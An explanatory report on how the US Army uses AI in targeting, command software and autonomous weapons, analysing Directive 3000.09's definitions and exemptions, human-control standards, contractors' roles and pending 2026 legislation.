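# AI in US Army weapons and command systems: keeping human control, and the role of defence contractors

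## What the Army is building, and who has a hand in it

The United States Army is putting artificial intelligence into the software that commanders use to direct a battle, the sensors on its vehicles and guns, and robots and drones that can carry out part of a mission without anyone steering them. Private companies build most of it. The Army's position is that people stay in charge of the use of force, though much of the policy behind that position comes from its parent department, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

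The Pentagon uses "artificial intelligence" to mean machines doing tasks that normally take human intelligence. This definition is broad enough to cover both a forecast of when a truck will need repair and a gun that aims itself. In February 2026, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published that October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

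### Three kinds of Army AI

A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who makes the decision. The Army's priority project of this kind is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which teams of vendors are prototyping with two divisions. Heininger (2025), writing for the Army in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, describes how the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to search sensor data and nominate targets. The commander reviews the nominations and decides whether to order a fire mission.

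Target recognition has a narrower use on vehicles and weapons that soldiers still operate. The Army plans to fit its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with AI sensors that detect and track enemy drones, according to *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), a summary of the GAO review by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

The Army's projects also include robots and drones. ULTRA, an off-road vehicle from the Seattle start-up Overland AI, drives itself to a point an operator picks on a laptop, and it can carry a machine gun, mines and explosive charges. In trials at an exercise in Morocco, covered by CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), a person still fired the gun by remote control. A company executive said that automating the firing would be technically possible. The phrase "fully autonomous", as applied to ULTRA, therefore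 describes only its driving, and it is worth checking what the phrase covers when it appears in a brochure.

These categories overlap, because the same recognition model can help a gunner or guide an uncrewed aircraft. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that an Army laboratory has been adapting its aided target recognition software for drones. The laboratory trains the software to spot hidden or camouflaged targets.

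### The kill chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and checking the result. The usual version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, an extract from a commercial military handbook, works through these steps for a small drone flying towards a base. The table follows that account and adds the points where AI can be used.

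| Step | What happens when a drone approaches | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Radar, cameras or microphones pick up something in the air | Software searches the sensor feeds for small, low-flying objects |
| Fix | The defenders work out what it is: an attack drone, a hobbyist's toy, a bird | A classifier labels the object |
| Track | Sensors follow it, and its path helps the defenders rank it against other threats | Software keeps the label on the right object and sorts the tracks by urgency |
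| Target | Someone confirms the identification and approves an attack under the law and the rules of engagement | Software nominates the target or recommends a weapon |
| Engage | The chosen weapon fires | The weapon aims itself, and some designs can also fire by themselves |
| Assess | The defenders check whether the drone is down and whether to shoot again | Software compares sensor data from before and after |

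The Army also has its own four-part targeting method, which its field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) sets out as decide, detect, deliver and assess. Deciding comes first because commanders settle which targets matter before anyone looks for them. The manual treats targeting as a command responsibility, whatever equipment the staff uses.

Most of the legal judgement happens in the fourth step of the table. But the person who approves a strike at that point usually sees only a label, a track and perhaps a recommendation, not the drone itself. Software may have produced all of these in the previous three steps. If the classifier labelled a hobbyist's toy as an attack drone, the approver would see that label with little to show it was wrong. AI can therefore influence a decision to kill even if it plays no part in firing the weapon.

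It also speeds up decisions. At the Morocco exercise, Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that a decision which might have taken two or three hours five years ago had taken three minutes. A person approved that target and ordered the artillery to strike. This is one officer's estimate about one drill, and it doesn't show how much of the three minutes the human check took.

### In, on and out of the loop

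Human control is commonly described by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon picks a target and attacks it. The Bullfrog, a gun turret for shooting down drones, illustrates the different positions. Allen Control Systems makes the turret, and the Army is paying to fit it to combat vehicles for tests, according to Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*.

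A human is in the loop when the turret finds and aims at a drone but waits to fire until a soldier looks at the picture and presses a button, which the soldier must do for each drone. A human is on the loop when the soldier switches the gun on to cover a patch of sky and it fires at whatever it classifies as a hostile drone, while the soldier watches and can stop it. Janes, the defence publisher, describes the Bullfrog this way. The human is out of the loop when the gun is left running with no soldier at the screen.

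Armies want the middle arrangement because a soldier may not have time to approve every shot. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is enough for a trained soldier to look and press the button. If ten drones arrive together, the soldier has less than two seconds for each. The case for letting the gun fire by itself is strong when the targets are machines and the people at risk are the ones under attack. But a soldier with under two seconds per drone can't do much supervising either, so someone who is officially on the loop may be out of it in practice, even though the gun hasn't changed.

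None of these phrases is a legal standard. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Before that, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive never used the phrase "human in the loop". Even a four-star general, Mike Murray of Army Futures Command, seemed to CSIS to have misread the policy when he said that a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal force on another human. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in how, when, where and why the weapon is used, not manual control of it.

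### Who controls what

The president commands the armed forces, picks the defence secretary and can set or scrap AI rules for the whole government. In *The Business of Military AI*, a critical study for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) consider the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warn that the Trump administration may weaken them further.

Pentagon leadership turns the president's wishes into orders. It writes Directive 3000.09, approves the weapons that need high-level review, and decides how fast the military adopts AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," he told senators at a hearing that spring, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Safeguards have had less attention. The division that helps the Pentagon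 follow its responsible-AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Congress controls funding and writes the statutes. It also requires the Pentagon to report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, any waiver under it, and, each year until the end of 2029, the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reporting requirements do not themselves let Congress make those decisions, and Toh and Ayoub argue that even basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and how well they work, often stay hidden from lawmakers.

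The Army's buyers are its programme offices and contracting commands, which write the requirements, choose the vendors and decide who may see or change the software. Col. Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army's command networks, described the service's offer to industry as "our data and access to warfighters". Companies cannot easily get either elsewhere, which gives the buyers something to bargain with.

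During operations, the unit using the system controls who sits at the screen, what training they have had, how many alerts they handle, and when the commander says no. With software such as NGC2, the unit's influence starts earlier, because soldiers help train and adjust the models that will later make suggestions to them.

Companies control the rest. Traditional weapons makers such as General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin and RTX build the vehicles, launchers and missiles, so they control much of the hardware that anyone else's AI has to fit into. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems, are newer and have grown faster than most comparable contractors. Both have orders for TITAN, an Army ground station for targeting intelligence that is now moving into production (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M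 delivery award*). Toh and Ayoub object that leaders of this industry also have a growing say in how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees the products they sell. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, is worried instead about excessive regulation and bureaucracy, which he thinks have already left the West unable to deter China.

The makers of general AI models were the last to become involved. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to prototype AI agents for military work. These firms control how a model behaves when they deliver it, and each can publish a usage policy that limits what customers may do with it. The Pentagon wants models without limits that could restrict lawful military uses, and it has fallen out with Anthropic over this. A model maker's role in a weapon can also be indirect. In one Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms, the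 contractor Applied Intuition planned to use an OpenAI model only to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions that machines can read.

### Project Maven

Commercial AI entered American targeting through Project Maven, which began as an effort to analyse drone video. By 2017 the military's drones were recording far more footage than its analysts could watch. On 26 April that year the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a two-page memo that put the new team under the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The team's first task was to supply software that could detect and classify objects in drone video and alert an analyst, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to fit the algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

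It started with a staff of six, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and a 2017 Department of Defense article gave the immediate goal as recognising 38 classes of objects. This would help with the finding and fixing stages of the kill chain. The memo did not give software any part in choosing what to strike.

Google was one of the companies working on Project Maven. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* recounts that details of Google's role spread among its employees within a year. Thousands of them signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Other companies continued building Maven. Google did not rule out military work permanently, and seven years later it was among the four companies that the Pentagon picked for AI agents.

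Palantir, another early participant, became the central supplier. It built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone and satellite images with radar, infrared, phone-location and social-media data, and gives commanders tools for finding and choosing targets. The Pentagon founded Project Maven itself, although CBS News credits Palantir with creating it. The Army was an early heavy user of Palantir's system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the system, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

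Over nine years, Maven moved along the kill chain from spotting objects towards recommending what to do about them, but it remained software that informs a person. Directive 3000.09 therefore does not apply to it, because the directive covers only weapons.

### Where control can be kept or lost

Many people have a say in whether the anti-drone gun's operator is really in control. Rules first determine whether the gun needs special approval before anyone builds it. Engineers then design it, with or without a stop button that works within the seconds available to the soldier. The contract determines whether the Army can inspect and correct the classifier itself or has to ask the company. Testing shows how the gun handles birds, friendly drones and an enemy trying to fool it, but only if the testers include those cases.

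Once a system is in use, human control depends on conditions its engineers did not set, such as how many guns one tired soldier is watching. Performance can also drift after a system leaves the test range, and three of the ten project officials GAO surveyed across the Pentagon did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. If a gun hits the wrong target, an inquiry has to reconstruct what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and what the soldier saw on the screen. Investigators can do that only if the system kept a record and they can obtain it, which may again depend on the contract.

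## Deciding whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon has a special approval process for autonomous weapons, but many weapons with autonomous functions never enter it, so how the Army classifies what it buys matters a good deal. The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out the definitions and the process. Both depend on what a weapon does after someone switches it on and before it attacks.

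### The definitions

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or a specific group of targets for attack.

An operator-supervised weapon, the directive's version of "human on the loop", is designed to let the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classifies it as a kind of autonomous weapon, although published accounts often describe it as a halfway category.

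A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Many "fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous.

Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon set to attack any tank of that model in a valley is choosing its own targets.

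These definitions don't mention artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a drone several decades old, can circle for up to nine hours, wait for a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, and dive on the source. As CSIS pointed out, ordinary software is enough for this, but the Harpy still counts as an autonomous weapon.

### From classification to approval

An Army programme office first has to ask whether the directive covers its system at all. Cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand are outside it, and so is anything that is not a weapon system. If the directive does apply, the office checks for four exemptions from senior review:

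- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their owners intend them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect a base with people on it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, from attacks that are very fast or very numerous, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at materiel;
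- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The first review deals mainly with the design and test plans, the second with what testing and training have demonstrated.

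Laboratory work and field experiments come before formal development, so they need no approval. But the directive's definition of fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, which matters because the Army buys much of its AI through prototype deals.

The process is weakest at the first step, where the Army itself decides whether its weapon is exempt. Acquisition rules should make it document that decision, but no senior official has to countersign. A Pentagon working group, made up entirely of government employees and serving officers, gives advice if the Army asks for it. The semi-autonomous exemption also depends on how the owners intend to use the weapon, so one of two identical drones could be exempt and the other not because their paperwork states different intended uses.

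In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if any of the four reviewing officials requests it. A waiver removes the need for the senior approvals, but the directive's requirements on design, testing and training still apply. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver can last. Under a law whose text the Emerging Technology Observatory has published, the Pentagon must notify Congress of each waiver and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

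### What the directive does not forbid

The directive allows an autonomous weapon to go ahead if it passes both reviews, though people often mistake the policy for a ban. When the new version came out, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought programme managers would treat the clearer procedure as permission to proceed. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but judged the directive an inadequate answer to the ethical and legal risks.

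The other common mistake is to think that the directive requires a human in the loop. General Murray made it, and so did Col. Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office and said in 2021 that existing policy obliged a person to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS answered that Pelini was "simply wrong", and found it remarkable that an officer in his job believed the policy forbade things it expressly exempts from senior review. *Fear & Loathing In AI* (Freedberg, 2019) quotes Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calling the idea "a common misconception". It persists inside the Pentagon. In June 2026 an unnamed official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop.

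The error can stop an officer from building a defence that the policy allows, and it can falsely reassure the public that a safeguard exists. The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser than the "meaningful human control" that many states and campaigners want. A commander might meet it while releasing a weapon that then picks its own targets.

### Four Army cases

TITAN, the Army's targeting ground station, supplies intelligence but does not fire weapons. Like the Maven software, it is not a weapon, so the directive does not require the senior review, testing, screen design or operator training that it requires for weapons. The Pentagon's broader AI commitments still apply, but they have less force. Its six responsible-AI tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told KJZZ that the memo did not have the standing of a department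 instruction. Four of the ten project officials in the GAO's survey said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

The answer would probably change if the Army connected the station to launchers so that its nominations triggered strikes without anyone's approval. The station and launchers together would then be selecting and engaging targets. An official could still argue that the station only supplied information. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms and does not itself specify how much of the connected equipment counts as part of the system.

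Target recognition on a crewed vehicle is easier to classify, because the vehicle's gun is plainly a weapon. One example is the Army's ATLAS project (Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System). In the design that Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) describes, software searches the sensor feeds and lists "objects of interest", and the crew can add or delete entries. The software then swings the gun towards the object the crew has chosen. The gunner looks through the sights and decides whether to fire. The firing pin cannot reach the weapon unless the gunner presses a palm switch.

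That makes ATLAS semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The Army still has to test it under realistic conditions, review its legality, give it a screen that trained soldiers can readily understand, and teach crews its limits.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the project's best-known critic, objected that the Army could easily remove the approval step, so the project was "lethal autonomy in all but name". He was right that the step would be easy to remove, since a small motor could press the switch. But the directive classifies weapons by their intended modes, not by every possible modification. Removing the gunner's approval would create an autonomous mode, and the Army would need senior approval first unless that mode fitted one of the other exemptions. A commander in the field may not make such a change without that senior approval either. These rules would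 work only if somebody reported the change, and a software update that removed the step would be easier to overlook than a motor on the trigger.

The publicity led the Army to reword its notice to industry. The new wording stressed that ATLAS would follow Pentagon policy on human control of lethal robots (Defense One, 2019), but it did not change the system's classification.

The Army already has autonomous weapons, as the directive defines them, in air defence. The Patriot missile system has an automatic mode for large salvos of fast missiles, in which the operator lets the computer select targets and fire by itself. The system needs no senior review when it is used under supervision to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against that kind of attack. The same exemption would cover the Bullfrog turret if it fired by itself at drones attacking the crewed vehicle it was mounted on.

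Since 2023, this exemption has also covered networked defences in which the weapon is away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense read this to mean that the weapon could still fire if the network failed and no supervisor was on site. That might save lives if an enemy had jammed the network before a missile attack, but it might also kill people if the system fired in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon, however, requires that the operator be able to intervene. The text doesn't specify whether the exemption or this requirement takes priority when the network fails.

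Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, saw a bigger gap in the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, which doesn't require the attack to be fast or massed. He told Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon to defend itself, and that if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though the cannon had not gone through senior review. The exemption's limit to materiel targets protects people less than it seems to, because tanks usually have people inside.

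The fourth case is an attack drone that flies to an area, finds something that matches its target list and strikes it. No exemption fits, so the Army needs both approvals or a waiver. Before development, the three officials would have to verify that the drone is designed to stay within the time and area the commander intended, and to break off or request instructions if it can't. They would also check that the plan accounts for risks to other people and objects nearby. Before fielding, they would need a completed legal review, results from tests that included enemy countermeasures, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone if it behaves in unintended ways.

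The same drone would not need the review if its orders were narrower. If an operator selects one formation of tanks and the drone only decides which of those tanks to hit, it is semi-autonomous, provided the Army has given it no autonomous mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, shows how quickly that classification can become uncertain. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one at a time, because the directive does not state how narrowly an operator must define a group or how long that selection remains valid.

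The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. TechSpot's *US Army addresses controversial killer robot program* quoted this rule during the argument over ATLAS. The 2023 version omits the rule. A drone built to choose new targets after losing its link would still need review because it would have an autonomous mode, but designers no longer have an explicit instruction against this.

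### How many weapons have been through it

Little public information exists on how the senior review has been used, and there is even less for the period after 2019. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that officials had waived it for any that did. In 2022 CSIS wrote that no Pentagon organisation had even tried to get a weapon through the review. CSIS took this as a sign of how demanding the process was, but it could equally mean that many weapons fall within the exemptions.

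Since the rewrite, officials have declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports the nearest thing to a disclosure. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said, "We have started that process", and that the details were "not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon was under review by then, but the remark could also refer to setting up the procedure. There are no public figures for reviews started, approvals, refusals or waivers.

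The directive lays down how officials can authorise an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and they could have done so in secret. Its text therefore doesn't support what Just Security considers a natural reading, that the military does not currently authorise any. The Congressional Research Service says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has such weapons or is developing them. Members of the defence committees may know more from the Pentagon's annual reports to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found in April 2026 that none of the big commercial models was publicly known to be in use inside an autonomous weapon.

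### The rewrite due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review of it every year. As of 5 December the Pentagon had published no new version, and no news report had described one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The 2023 text is the latest public version.

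The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update will contain. Trump wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but he also wants military AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether anyone had properly studied what a hurried revision could do to American troops, and how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including strikes that began with a recommendation from decision-support software. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) added that the Pentagon had been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the existing review. Horowitz, who had left government, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

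The Pentagon is reorganising without waiting for the revised directive. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots to reach initial operation by October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists include career fields for robotics and new buying powers, but not the revised directive.

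### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

In *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should cover the software that directs weapons. The directive defines autonomy by function, they say, but people still apply it to objects such as drones and missiles. They expect the decision to strike to move into command software, which the directive doesn't cover, as that software takes over matching targets to weapons. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software commanding one. They also want the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from its use in Ukraine.

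Their definition would not change the status of a ground station whose target nominations an officer has to approve, because the station can't engage anything without that officer. It would make a difference if the Army removed the approval and connected the station to launchers, since nobody could then argue that the software was only supplying information. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That claim doesn't follow from their definition, and it would bring in much other military software as well as the ground station, even with the officer's approval still required.

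Just Security recommends that the Pentagon keep the present categories but explain how tightly an operator must define a target group, and which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The Pentagon would still have to decide the ground station's status, though the advice on target groups would affect that decision. If a station nominates "armoured vehicles in this square" and a commander approves the entry, the weapon sent there will choose its own targets. Requiring a tighter definition would make it harder to treat the approved entry as the commander's selection of targets.

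The practical objection to a broad definition is that it could require too many reviews. Command software changes often, and even though the present rule requires a new review only when a change is substantial, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could have to repeatedly approve updates to a program that doesn't fire weapons. The argument for a broad definition is that such software already has influence. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

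The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this version leaves more to the Pentagon than a Senate bill on the same subject, and the legislation's path through Congress is uncertain.

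For the TITAN ground station, something like the House approach looks better than either a full senior review or the present exclusion. The directive's rules for semi-autonomous weapons already include suitable requirements: realistic testing, a screen that operators can understand, and training in what the software gets wrong. The Army could apply these to TITAN without calling it an autonomous weapon, and seek the three signatures only if it planned to let the station's target nominations trigger a strike without anyone's approval.

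## Specifying what the human must be able to do

Classifying a weapon determines which officials have to review it, but the Army also needs a standard of human control so that engineers can decide what to put on a soldier's screen and how long the soldier needs to look at it before the gun fires. The two main candidates are Directive 3000.09's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the stricter "meaningful human control", under which a person understands each use of force, can influence it and is accountable for it.

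### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

The Pentagon's wording is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and between functions of the same weapon. Someone planning to destroy a bridge may have days to study it, while the crew of a Patriot battery has seconds to stop a missile. A rule strict enough for the bridge strike could delay the crew long enough to get them killed. Extra human involvement doesn't always protect bystanders either, since a frightened soldier steering a munition by hand can miss.

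It's very hard to show that anyone has fallen short of this standard because, as the Arms Control Association points out, the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Suppose a gun shoots down a friendly aircraft after its operator had two seconds to approve the shot. The Army could say that two seconds was appropriate in the middle of an attack, and the directive sets no minimum time that would prove it wrong.

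Campaigners want a standard that would rule some weapons out. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes the treaty that they and many governments favour. It would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, along with any that target people. Other autonomous weapons could operate only under such control. The gun with the two-second approval would probably not meet this standard, because its operator could hardly have understood the shot. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate" until someone lists the conditions that human control must meet.

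*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, bases its account of human control on a theory of free will. In that theory, people control what they do if their actions respond to reasons and come from their own decision-making process. The paper's version for machines has two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

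Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Soldiers using an anti-drone gun want it to protect them, but also to spare a friendly drone carrying blood to a field hospital. If the gun's software can't distinguish the friendly drone from an attacker, it fails the tracking condition. Engineers can test for this by changing the relevant fact, for instance by flying the same drone with and without its friendly signal, and checking whether the gun behaves differently.

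Tracing means that the result leads back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and that others could rightly blame them for its effects. This condition can easily fail because the necessary knowledge may be split between people, so that nobody has all of it. For example, the engineer may know that the software confuses large birds with drones but not that the Army has put the gun beside a wetland, while the commander knows about the wetland but not about the software's confusion.

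Neither condition requires a soldier to approve every shot. A gun that fires by itself at a narrow class of targets could meet both. A gun that needs a soldier's approval could still fail both if the soldier sees only a label and nobody in the chain knows how often the label is wrong. This account of meaningful control is closer to the Pentagon's position than the slogans make it sound, but it is much stricter about weapons that attack people. An attack should stop if the target is surrendering, so a weapon that can't recognise surrender fails the tracking condition.

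One objection to the account is that "the relevant reasons" can be as vague as "appropriate". A commander's reasons for attacking may conflict with a lawyer's reasons for waiting, and no engineer can test a gun against every fact that might matter in a war. The Army should keep the freedom to set different levels for different weapons, but before anyone uses a weapon, it should write down what the operator must know and be able to do, and in how many seconds. An inquiry can then check whether the Army met its own specification.

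### No treaty definition before 2028

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that decides by consensus. The latest round ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Around 100 countries had supported binding rules, according to a Reuters story summarised in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

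The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a nonbinding instrument. According to Newsweek, as relayed in Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, it argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that governments can update voluntary rules faster than binding ones, and that a treaty would divide countries that ratify it from those that don't. It also argued that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians. That is plausible for a weapon that can break off an attack when a bus drives into view, but it depends on the design, and each design would need test results to support the claim.

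### The Senate's checklist

Congress has come closer to a usable definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a definition in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. The committee took most of the draft's language on autonomy from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

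Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines the new term as the ability to understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure that it complies with the law. This definition is close to that of meaningful human control.

The left column of the table lists the committee's main design requirements. The right column suggests what the Army could ask the maker of an anti-drone gun to demonstrate for each. Those tests are illustrations and do not come from the bill.

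| Requirement | What the maker could have to demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | One soldier can follow every object the gun might fire at, with as many in the air as the Army expects |
| A means to intervene or terminate | The stop button halts the gun within half a second, even during a burst |
| Fail-safes that enable manual control | When testers jam the data link or feed a sensor false signals, the gun holds fire and the soldier can take over |
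| Monitoring data | The screen shows the camera picture beside the label, how reliable such labels have been, and any sensor that has failed |
| Records of targeting data and logic | An investigator can replay what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and what the soldier did |

The draft also requires compliance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. But a gun with every feature in the table is still of little use if its crew is untrained, or if the soldier who takes manual control hasn't identified a target by eye for a year. To address this, Kelly's bill requires regular tests of soldiers' skill at identifying targets and fighting without the automation.

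Its qualifications are a bigger weakness. In the committee's text of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision only "when appropriate given system design". A company could build a drone with no radio link and then argue that this design made supervision inappropriate. Kelly's bill applies the same qualification to the stop mechanism and the fail-safes, but not to monitoring data or records. If the Army borrows the list for its own contracts, it should first decide what supervision the mission needs and then require a design that allows it.

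The draft also sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk to life if they malfunctioned, and Level 2 covers those that would pose a moderate or high risk. These levels measure danger, despite their name. They could help an official decide how thoroughly to test a weapon, but an engineer who learns that a gun is Level 2 still doesn't know what its operator has to do. The draft bars autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), so the strength of the ban depends on how that phrase is defined.

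None of this is law yet. A vote to open debate in the full Senate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost, so the vote is little guide to support for the AI provisions. The House passed its own version eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a compromise, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, and any bill unfinished by then must start again.

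The House instead asked for new Pentagon policy on AI that influences decisions to use force. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, this policy would cover planning, developing targets, choosing weapons for them and recommending attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human control of autonomous weapons. A compromise could usefully combine the House's scope with the Senate's checklist. The Senate's list mentions "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but several of its items, such as stopping a weapon during a mission, make little sense for software that only nominates targets.

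### Ten drones in 50 seconds

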